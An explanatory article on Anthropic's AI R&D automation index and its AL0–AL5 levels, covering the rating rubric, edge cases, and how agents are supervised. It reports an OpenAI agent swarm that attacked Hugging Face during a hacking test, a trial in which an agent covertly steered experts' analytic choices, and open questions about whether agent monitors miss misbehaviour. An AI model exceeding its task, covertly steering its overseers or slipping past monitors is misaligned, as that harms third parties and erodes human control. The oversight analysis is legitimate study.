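# The Anthropic R&amp;D Automation Index and its automation levels, AL0 to AL5

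## Why Anthropic began publishing how much AI builds AI

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index on 17 September 2026. The index estimates the share of the company's work on new AI models that Claude, its own AI, does. Claude is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then reason and write text and computer code. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development as of August, on a scale of automation levels that the research group Epoch AI had proposed in June. None of the work had reached the top level, at which AI operates with full autonomy.

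The index describes how a company makes its models, whereas most published figures about AI describe what a finished model can do.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building one into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training, the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers are good. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out which ideas to try next.

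Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on AI research and development in July 2025. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* defines the term as scientific and engineering work that improves what AI systems can do. Anthropic's category is somewhat wider because it also includes research on making models safe.

In both engineering and research, jobs differ in how much the person doing them has to decide. Anthropic illustrates this with the career of an employee. A newcomer gets a task that someone else has already specified, such as fixing an export button that doesn't work. A more experienced employee gets a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. The company reported that by June 2026, Claude could find its own method for solving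 an underspecified engineering problem and could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it remained much weaker at choosing the goals.

### Agents, and AI that builds its successor

Claude does this work as an agent. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. An agent assigned to fix a program that crashes can open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line, and repeat until the program no longer crashes. It can also start other agents and give them parts of the job.

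Anthropic's staff went through this change in about three years. Until 2023 they wrote their code and documents themselves. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. The models also became able to complete longer tasks. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours.

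In one example from the June report, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally have expected it to take two or three days.

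If AI took over all of AI development, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. The successor could then do the same, and the speed of progress would depend on computing power and the AI's own ability, not on human working hours. In June, Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

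An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 shows some of the ways AI still falls short of fully automating research. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

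A sceptic can argue that choosing the problem, the part left to humans, is most of research, and that an AI which cannot do it is only a capable assistant. Anthropic answers that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is good at that kind of work. The company concedes that more data and computing power may not produce good judgement, and that a shortage of chips or electricity could stall progress, though it thinks a stall unlikely. Participants in the CSET workshop were also divided, and some saw AI's use in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. CSET nevertheless concluded that the possibility of a sudden, dangerous acceleration was serious enough to prepare for.

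### What tests of finished models leave out

People outside the companies had little evidence for judging which view was right. Public knowledge of AI progress comes mostly from benchmarks, standard tests that researchers run on finished models. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and bug report, then checks whether its fix passes the project's own tests. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. Models now score close to 100% on both.

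Such scores are evidence that a model could help to build AI, but they don't show whether its makers used it that way, for which parts of the job, or how closely they supervised it. Suppose two laboratories release models with identical scores, but one took a year and hundreds of engineers, while the other took a few months and had agents write most of the code and run most of the experiments. The second laboratory would probably have its next model much sooner, and the scores would not show this. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed Korean summary of the September publication, argues that outsiders need to look at the production process to connect what goes into a model, such as computing power, with what comes out, and so estimate when the next one will arrive.

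The relevant records, including code repositories, agent logs and schedules of who used which chips, are private, and until recently outsiders had only what the companies chose to release. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

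Companies also have a commercial reason to keep such records private, since evidence of how a laboratory works so fast may help a rival do the same. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers".

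### From June to September 2026

The June report was Anthropic's first large attempt to fill this gap with its own data. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies AI's effects on society, and published it on 4 June. According to its best-known figure, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

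By August a popular post had misread the figure as showing that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) pointed out that the figure counted code, not people. A deeper limitation is that code is only one of several products of AI research and development, and counting who wrote it doesn't show who decided what it should do. Anthropic gave a similar caution about another of its figures, that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It wrote that lines of code measure quantity and that the true gain in productivity was almost certainly smaller. A measure of how far AI builds AI would have to include experiments and decisions as well as code.

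Meanwhile, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than people could understand or control them. The signatories argued that competitive pressure made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The statement launched with 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and had 1,386 by mid-September. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

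On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models' capabilities, for two reasons. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, attacked Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform unrelated to their task. His warning that drew the most attention, which Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, was that a more capable swarm with similar faults might seize computers across the internet within a year or less.

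Amodei used "recursive self-improvement" more loosely than Anthropic had in June. He meant the whole process by which AI contributes to its successors, which he wrote was already starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic's June definition requires AI to build its successors without people, and that had not started. A reader who misses the difference will think Anthropic announced far more in September than it did.

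Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training and technical progress continued. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access similar to employees', coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In November Amodei added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

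Any agreement on speed needs a way to measure how fast a company is moving. Five days after the essay, the Anthropic Institute published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Favaro wrote it with Phillie Wright, and Clark set the direction of the research. Other Anthropic researchers built the technical proof of concept, and at a workshop, outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposals. The stated aim was to give the public, independent evaluators and governments a better view of what happens inside the labs. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that the company also described its methods so that competitors could take the same measurements. The embedded evaluators would then monitor the numbers along with the company's safety practices.

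The piece came soon after Amodei's essay, but its data are from July and August, so Anthropic had begun measuring before the call to slow down. Still, Anthropic chose what to measure, did the measuring and had an argument that the results could support. It also had investors to consider. By early November, Chan and Huamani reported, it was weeks away from what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Anthropic said it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

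Headlines focused on the share of work that AI leads, as in Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic published that figure alongside measurements of how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

### Oversight of agents and the division of compute

As people hand more work to agents, they have more agents to monitor. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform alone, according to Park. Anthropic reported that automated monitoring covered all agent actions and blocked 0.002% of them, or about one in 50,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

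There are so few human reviews for so many agents that machines do nearly all of this oversight. The very low rate of blocking could mean that the agents hardly ever attempt anything they shouldn't, or that the monitoring misses much of what they attempt. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch misbehaviour planted by testers. Park's requirements for outside verification include publishing these detection rates and independent attempts to defeat the monitors.

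Compute, the processing power of the chips that AI runs on, is the main physical input to AI development. Anthropic argued that it is also among the easiest inputs to verify, which could make it an important tool in a future agreement on the pace of AI development. The company examined its own compute use from 13 to 20 July 2026 and found that 6% of the compute used for AI research and development went to safety research. In the portion of that work led by AI, the share was 12%.

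The share of compute spent on safety research is a poor guide to the effort Anthropic puts into it, although 6% does sound small beside the company's stated priorities. A single large training run can use more compute than many safety experiments on existing models. The figure also covers only one week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety research, which can reasonably be defined more broadly or narrowly. Another laboratory's 6% would be comparable only if both published their definitions and let someone else reclassify a random sample of the work.

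## What the six automation levels mean

The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which Epoch AI researchers Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published on 17 June 2026. They were unhappy with how experts forecast the automation of AI research. Forecasters usually extend a trend, and they tend to pick one that is easy to measure, such as growth in computing power or the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Neither of these directly shows how much of a researcher's job AI has taken over. So the researchers broke the job into tasks, more than sixty in their first list, and rated how automated each one was from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings later would produce a trend line for automation itself.

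Denain, Kwon and Ho offered the ratings as a first attempt and called them "quite subjective". Epoch AI published the piece in a newsletter for "more opinionated or informal takes", with a notice that the views were the authors' and not necessarily Epoch AI's. The rubric is under a hundred words, but a companion document adds examples for each rating.

### Epoch AI's rubric and Anthropic's wording

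Epoch AI's post numbers the ratings 0 to 5, and Anthropic writes them as AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for "automation level". The table's middle column closely paraphrases Epoch AI's rubric. The right-hand column follows *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on Anthropic's publication by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Level | Epoch AI's rubric, June 2026 | Anthropic's levels, September 2026, as IT之家 reported them |
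|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used: AI adds nothing | No AI involvement |
| AL1 | Marginal: AI is handy now and then for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but the same people do the work in the same way | No separate label |
| AL2 | Assists: AI makes parts of the task meaningfully faster or better, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI assists |
| AL3 | Collaborates: AI does large chunks under close human direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | AI collaborates |
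| AL4 | Leads: after a high-level request, AI completes most of the task from start to finish, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output | AI leads: it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt, and people only supervise |
| AL5 | Autonomous: AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement | Fully autonomous: people do not need to step in |

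The IT之家 and Epoch AI versions agree on the names of most levels, but IT之家 gives only five labels for the six levels, leaving out Epoch AI's "marginal" rating. This omission has little effect on the headline figure, the AI-led share, which is the share of work at AL4 or higher.

The wording differs more at AL4. In Epoch AI's version, the person supervises, steers and approves, while IT之家 mentions only supervision, perhaps to save space. Taken literally, the shorter wording would cover supervised work that goes into use without anyone's approval.

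The difference is larger at AL5. Epoch AI allows "little or no human involvement", whereas IT之家's version of Anthropic's definition allows none. Suppose an agent runs a job every night and an engineer has to step in for two minutes a month. The job would probably be AL5 under Epoch AI's rubric but AL4 under the stricter wording. Because the stricter wording makes AL5 harder to reach, Anthropic's finding that no work has reached it is weaker evidence of close human involvement than it would be if the company had kept Epoch AI's "little". However, IT之家 was paraphrasing an English text in Chinese, and such a small difference in wording could come from the translation.

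At AL4, the label "leads" means only that Claude works out how to do the job and does most of it. A person still decides what the project is for, although in ordinary English that decision belongs to whoever leads the project.

### A failed data pipeline

Anthropic illustrates AL4 with a failed data pipeline. A data pipeline is a chain of programs that collects raw data, cleans it and passes it on, for instance to a training run. One might stop overnight because a supplier changed its date format and a program in the chain can't read the new files.

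At AL4, an engineer tells Claude that the pipeline is down and asks it to find the cause and get the data moving again. Claude reads the error logs, traces the failure to the program that can't read the dates, compares old files with new ones, writes a converter and tests it on a sample. The engineer follows along, notices that Claude plans to discard any file it can't convert, and tells it to set those files aside instead. Then she approves the change, and Claude restarts the pipeline. Claude does nearly all the work, including choosing the method, but the engineer sets the goal and makes the final decision.

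At AL3, the engineer runs the investigation. She suspects the file format has changed and asks Claude for a script that compares yesterday's files with today's. After seeing the result, she decides to convert the dates as the files arrive and asks Claude to write the converter and tests. Then she adds the converter to the pipeline. Claude may have written every line of code, but she chose the steps and each request covered only one.

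At AL2, she finds the fault herself. Claude explains an obscure error message and drafts the converter, saving her perhaps one hour of a four-hour job, and she reads every line before using it. (If she had only looked up a date format and tidied her report of the incident with Claude's help, the job would be AL1.)

At AL5, Claude does the job without a person asking. When the pipeline stops, a monitoring program starts Claude, which finds the fault, repairs it, tests the repair and restarts the pipeline while the engineer is asleep. She might read a one-line notice about it the next morning. If the repair had to wait for her to press a button, the job would be AL4 under Anthropic's wording, even if she gave it little thought.

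### Three things in one number

Between AL2 and AL5 in this example, Claude does more of the work, the engineer's instructions become less detailed, and she checks less. The scale combines all three into one number. This works as long as they change together, but one can change without the others.

Suppose a team asks an agent to make some training code run faster, without saying how. The agent rewrites thousands of lines, and two engineers spend a week reading every line because a mistake could ruin an expensive training run. The agent does most of the work from a high-level request, as at AL4, but people review everything, as at AL2.

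A researcher might instead write an exact forty-step procedure for testing a model. An agent runs it every night, and nobody looks at the results unless a score drops sharply. The researcher directs the work more closely than in the pipeline example, which suggests AL3, but the results are checked as lightly as at AL5. An ordinary scheduled program could run much of this procedure, and laboratories had those long before they had agents, so being able to leave something running overnight isn't much evidence of advanced AI.

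Epoch AI's rubric has no rule for such mixed cases, and it covers the three components unevenly. The AL2 description covers who reviews the work, but the AL3 description does not, and the AL5 description omits who set the goal. A rater who requires every part of a level's description to fit would give the rewritten training code AL2. A rater who looks for the closest overall match would probably choose AL4, and only the AL4 rating would add to the AI-led share. How often raters actually differ depends on their evidence and instructions.

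The same problem arises in other uses of agents. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for software engineers, Osmani (2026) argues that nearly every debate about autonomy mixes up questions that people should keep separate. Osmani thinks a single scale worked fairly well when the main question was how far to trust one agent, but that one level can't describe an engineer who runs many agents at once.

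In *The Capability Ladder*, Ruggles (2026) proposes a record for computing teachers, who can't tell from a working program whether a student understood how an agent made it. The record has separate entries for how the system is arranged, what it has authority to do, and what judgement the student exercised. Ruggles reports no results from students, so whether teachers can apply the entries consistently is unknown. A similar record for AI research would at least separate the rewritten training code from the nightly test. It would also be harder to summarise in a headline, because it would produce three separate distributions instead of a single figure like 26%.

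The direction component also has no separate level for choosing the problem, the most senior responsibility in the employee's career that Anthropic described in June. The earlier step in that career, from being given a specified task to being given a goal, roughly matches the step from AL3 to AL4. An agent that repairs pipelines unattended and an agent that decides what the next model should be good at would both be AL5, although only the second would be doing the part of research that Anthropic regards as Claude's main weakness. A laboratory could therefore reach AL5 in much of its routine maintenance and still be far from recursive self-improvement.

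### What Claude can do and what it does

The published wording leaves unclear whether a level describes what AI can do or what it actually does. Epoch AI rated tasks by "how much we think current AIs automate" them and hoped the list would help to show "what AI can and can't automate", which sounds like a measure of ability. But the lowest level is "not used", and AL1 applies when AI hasn't changed how people do the work, both of which describe practice. IT之家's article is also ambiguous, since it says that AI *can* complete most of a task at AL4 but explains that Claude rated tasks by studying how people and agents had carried them out.

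The practice reading is the right one for Anthropic's index. The company says the index measures "how much of AI R&D is performed by AI itself", and it drew on internal records of work that had taken place. A test of ability would have needed trials in which Claude attempted each task under controlled conditions. Epoch AI's researchers worked from published research and brainstorming, without a laboratory's internal records, so their ratings could only be estimates under either reading.

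Automation in practice can lag behind what a model is able to do. Claude may be able to restart a training run, but if a security rule reserves the restart for a person, the work stays at a lower level. Cost, habit and distrust can have the same effect. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that has thoroughly reshaped its workflows around AI. Another company with the same models but older workflows would probably get lower ratings.

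People can also hand over more work than AI can do well, and the rubric has no minimum standard of quality. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test, but they were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The heaviest delegators would tend to score highest on the automation scale. The sample was small and participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't establish that delegation caused the errors, but it does show that a higher automation level doesn't guarantee sound results.

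A better model can raise the levels, but a company could record the same rise with an unchanged model by relaxing an approval rule or giving its staff better tools.

### Hard cases at the boundaries

If a person dictates each step and AI writes everything, the work is at AL3. AL4 involves a high-level request. The share of code that AI writes doesn't distinguish the two levels, so Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for code written by Claude is compatible with either. The length of the instructions is also a poor guide, because three pages about what a program must achieve can leave every decision about the method open, while a one-line order to change a particular number leaves none. A rater would do better to identify the choices that affected the result and find out who made them.

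Work that an engineer approves without reading is harder to classify. It is formally AL4 because a person approved the output, but in practice it is close to AL5 because it would have gone ahead in the same way without her. Epoch AI's wording, "little or no human involvement", could cover a two-second click to approve the work. Anthropic's stricter wording keeps the work out of AL5 as long as the system has to wait for that click. A company could therefore keep its AL5 share at zero by requiring a click at the end of every job.

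People probably approve some work by AI agents without reading it. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half of the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to see and by monitoring whole chains of agents. These figures don't measure how many approvals were careless, and a good summary or an automatic test may catch more errors than a tired person reading code. But a person's approval can't generally mean that they read everything. Better evidence would be how often people reject or change what agents give them, and how long they spend before approving it.

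A similar difficulty arises when one person supervises hundreds of tasks. With 200 tasks in a 40-hour week, each gets an average of 12 minutes of attention. With 2,000, each gets 72 seconds, a tenth as much, even if the agents' work is the same. Under Epoch AI's wording, the tasks would move from AL4 to AL5 at some unspecified point between those two workloads. Under Anthropic's wording, they would stay at AL4 until some tasks got no attention at all.

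In practice, a busy supervisor will check only some tasks, say one in ten. Taken individually, the tasks she checks are AL4 and the ones she skips are AL5. It is also reasonable to call them all AL4, because she might have checked any of them and the agents' work went into use under her supervision. The rubric allows both answers. Anthropic's index rates categories of work rather than individual tasks, so the mixture gets a single rating either way.

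The size of the unit matters even more when agents delegate to other agents. An engineer might ask one agent to improve a test suite, and that agent might start a hundred others and give each a precise assignment. Because the rubric mentions only direction by people, a rater who scores each assignment separately would find no person involved and could record a hundred jobs at AL5. Rated as a whole, the project is one job at AL4, because the engineer made a high-level request and will approve the result.

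The whole project is a better unit to rate than each small assignment, because the assignments exist only to fulfil the engineer's request. Anthropic's results suggest that it rates work at roughly that scale. The index found nothing at AL5, which would be unlikely if it rated every delegated piece separately, since Anthropic's agents delegate so much to other agents. Osmani describes a manager agent that starts when triggered, assigns work, checks the results and brings back only the decisions that a person must make. This arrangement is AL4 as long as people have any decisions left to make, and it approaches AL5 as those decisions become fewer.

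The levels are ranks, and the step from AL0 to AL1 may not be as big as the step from AL3 to AL4, so an average of levels has no clear meaning. For example, suppose AI attempts every job of a certain kind and fails half the time, after which a person starts again and does the job alone. Averaging the AL4 successes with the AL0 failures would give AL2, but AL2 describes a different arrangement, in which a person leads the work and AI helps with parts.

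Whether AI contributes anything in this case depends on how long its work takes to check. Let *T* be the time a person needs to do the job alone, *c* the time needed to check AI's attempt, and *p* the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt is useless, the person spends an average of *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* per job, so AI saves time only when *c* is less than *pT*. If a job takes four hours alone and AI succeeds half the time, checking has to take less than two hours. If checking takes one hour, the average falls from four hours to three. If it takes three hours, the average rises to five, and the team would be better off without AI even though AI completes half of the jobs.

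The most informative rating splits the category, with the successful half at AL4 and the other half counted as human work. If a rater has to give one level, AL4 is too high because it requires success on most of the work, not half. AL4 would be right if the person usually fixed the failed attempts with a correction or two, since AL4 includes steering but not starting again from scratch.

### Whether the supervising person decides

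Even someone who reads everything carefully may not be the one who decides. As the levels are defined, people make the decisions at AL3 and correct and approve at AL4. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption behind such arrangements, that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the choices that matter. Three researchers tested that assumption in a randomized trial, published by Anthropic on 27 October.

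In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative, which ran an advisory service that farms could choose to join. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The board wanted a gain of roughly 3 to 4% to extend the service. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

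The analysis involved five decisions: four choices of method, each with two defensible options, and the final recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists some of the method choices. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. Another was whether to compare farms' productivity levels, after adjusting for other differences, or to use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in productivity at farms that joined with the change at farms that didn't.

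For each of the five, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants didn't know about the coin flips. Because the agent's preference was random, any tendency for participants to choose the option it favoured had to come from its influence, not from a shared view of the right method.

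On the four choices of method, participants took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The trial's main estimate is that people chose a given option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, which is about the difference between 86% and 14%. For roughly seven decisions in ten, a different coin flip would have led to a different choice. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to abandon it if the agent disagreed than if it agreed.

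The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much less certain. The estimate was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. But the recommendation depended on the earlier choices. Knowing only which methods the agent had favoured, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common one. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% result. It still points to a problem for approval at AL4, because a supervisor who examines the conclusion closely but approves the choice of method without scrutiny may unknowingly let the agent determine the conclusion.

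The participants' own accounts would have revealed little of this. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants mostly remembered their decisions correctly, but over half thought they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. A rater who relied on interviews or written justifications would find plenty of evidence that these experts had made the decisions, and might well choose AL3. The coin flips suggest a higher level, at least if direction means determining how the work goes.

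Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. People also had some reason to trust the agent's work in general. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Someone who sees an agent get the technical work right may sensibly accept its advice on a close call. The trial can't distinguish people who found the agent's arguments convincing from people who just went along with them. It also doesn't show that experts would accept a bad or dangerous choice as readily as a defensible one.

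KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out a weakness in the trial's procedure. The researchers registered their plan of analysis only after the first 17 participants, a third of the total, had started. Registering a plan in advance is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The late registration is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points, but the less certain results deserve more caution. So does the finding that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence, because a trial with only 50 people could easily have missed a moderate difference between experts and relative beginners.

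Anthropic's own engineers might do better or worse than the participants. They know their systems well, face real consequences and can often run the code to see who was right, while the trial focused on questions that no test could settle. But an engineer supervising at AL4 sees less of the work than the participants did and has many other agents to supervise. The trial also assigned the agent's side at random. In ordinary use, agents made from one model tend to share preferences, so they could push many teams towards the same answer. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of a false consensus and suggested that agents either present the strongest case for both options or ask for the user's view first.

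A laboratory could check its own supervision in the same way. It could take a random sample of jobs with two acceptable approaches, have the agent propose one by coin flip, and count how often the final product followed the proposal. This would give direct evidence about who decides, which a record of approvals can't provide.

### Driving automation and the role of the user

IT之家 compares the automation levels with the ratings for self-driving cars, which SAE International, a standards organisation for vehicle engineering, also numbers from 0 to 5. But levels with the same number aren't equivalent. At SAE Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver has to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car needs no human backup within the conditions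 it was designed for, and at Level 5 it has no such limits.

At AL4, a person supervises and corrects the work throughout, much like a driver at SAE Level 2. Readers who assume AL4 is like SAE Level 4 will imagine far more independence than the rubric describes. SAE levels also describe how a car's features are designed, so a Level 2 feature is still Level 2 if the driver misuses it by falling asleep. Levels in Anthropic's index describe how the work is actually done, which means it moves towards AL5 when a supervisor stops paying attention.

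Feng and colleagues' 2025 levels of agent autonomy are closer in subject, and they define each level by the role of the user. From the lowest level to the highest, the user is an operator, who directs the agent; a collaborator, who shares the work; a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice; an approver, whom it asks for permission; and an observer, who only watches and can stop it. These roles indicate little about how much of the work the agent does, but they describe the person's part more precisely than the automation levels do, and they would divide AL4 usefully. An engineer whom Claude asks what to do with unreadable files is a consultant, and one who only clicks to release the repair is an approver, but both repairs would count equally towards Anthropic's 26%.

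## Which work is counted

The list of work that Anthropic rates determines whether those two repairs count towards the 26%. Calculating a share of work requires such a list, and AI research and development has no standard one. Epoch AI's researchers wrote theirs from published research and brainstorming, while Anthropic made its list from a month of its employees' records.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

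Epoch AI made its list because its researchers distrusted forecasts that extend an easily measured trend. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* extends the growth of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) five years ahead, to the level at which AI might do an AI researcher's job. Epoch AI objected that this level is a guess, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to match the best researchers.

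The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* instead forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder" by extending the trend in METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the tests behind that trend leave out much of what researchers do. They include tasks like adapting a small, old language model to a new purpose, but not coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear test of success. Epoch AI's researchers call the mistake of relying on such tests "streetlighting", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

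Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* explains why with the examples of secretaries and software engineers. Technology has dramatically changed their daily work but has not fully automated either occupation. A measure that recorded only whether the occupation still existed would have missed the change.

Economists mostly take their lists of tasks from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills they involve. They have used it to estimate how many American workers have jobs that language models might heavily affect, and how much AI might add to economic growth. The closest match in O\*NET to a researcher at a frontier laboratory is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving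 computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI engineer does fits that description, including repairing a failed data pipeline and designing a computing cluster. Claude might lead the repair but barely contribute to the design, so a single rating for both would not be very informative.

So Denain, Kwon and Ho wrote a list for AI research alone. It has six categories that follow the research cycle, and each category has subcategories with their own inputs and outputs. The fourth category, "Run", covers carrying out training runs and making AI systems available to the public. It has three subcategories:

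- monitoring runs
- keeping large computing clusters healthy and busy
- keeping finished models working reliably for their users

"Monitoring runs" means watching training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge, and fixing runs that go wrong. The individual tasks first appear below this, in the third layer.

The researchers split a task where AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. When a training run starts to go wrong, for example, an ordinary alarm can detect that the model's errors have jumped, and an agent may be able to trace the jump to a faulty chip. Deciding whether to abandon a run that has already cost millions takes judgement that AI may acquire later. Under the rule, these would be three separate tasks. The researchers also divided work more finely where it depends on "taste", such as deciding whether to try a promising training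 recipe at a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will have taste.

They considered organising the list by stages of a model's development, from its first training on large amounts of text to its everyday use. They decided against it because writing code for experiments happens at several stages, so it would be listed several times, and other tasks fit no stage well.

With this splitting rule, the list clearly shows which parts of the job AI has and hasn't taken over. The rule also requires the researchers to guess the order in which activities will be automated before they measure it. If they guess wrong and leave two very different activities in one task, the rating will hide the difference between them, as O\*NET does.

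Epoch AI lists other weaknesses. The researchers may have missed tasks or described them badly, and some tasks may overlap. Tasks can also disappear, and new ones may replace them. For example, people write memos to summarise what they learned from an experiment, but AI systems may not need memos if they can communicate with each other in other ways. More fundamentally, AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list based on human work would then miss most of what mattered. Even a complete list would not show how close AI was to a runaway acceleration, because nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before that could happen.

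### How Anthropic built its task basket

For each week of July 2026, Anthropic randomly sampled 20% of the staff in its model-development departments. A Claude agent then used Slack messages and internal documents to reconstruct what each of them had done that week.

The result was about 15,000 tasks. According to IT之家, Anthropic sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, or nodes, of which 378 are at the finest level. These finest nodes hold about 40 tasks each on average. For example, an engineer's task of finding out why an evaluation job timed out could belong to a node for debugging evaluation jobs, within a broader node for evaluation software.

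The other 164 nodes are broader groupings, so counting all 542 would include the same work more than once. This makes the 378 finest nodes the natural units for a share.

Anthropic then froze the list. At each measurement, Claude gathers evidence on how people and agents currently do the work in the task basket, and a separate Claude instance, the judge, assigns the levels.

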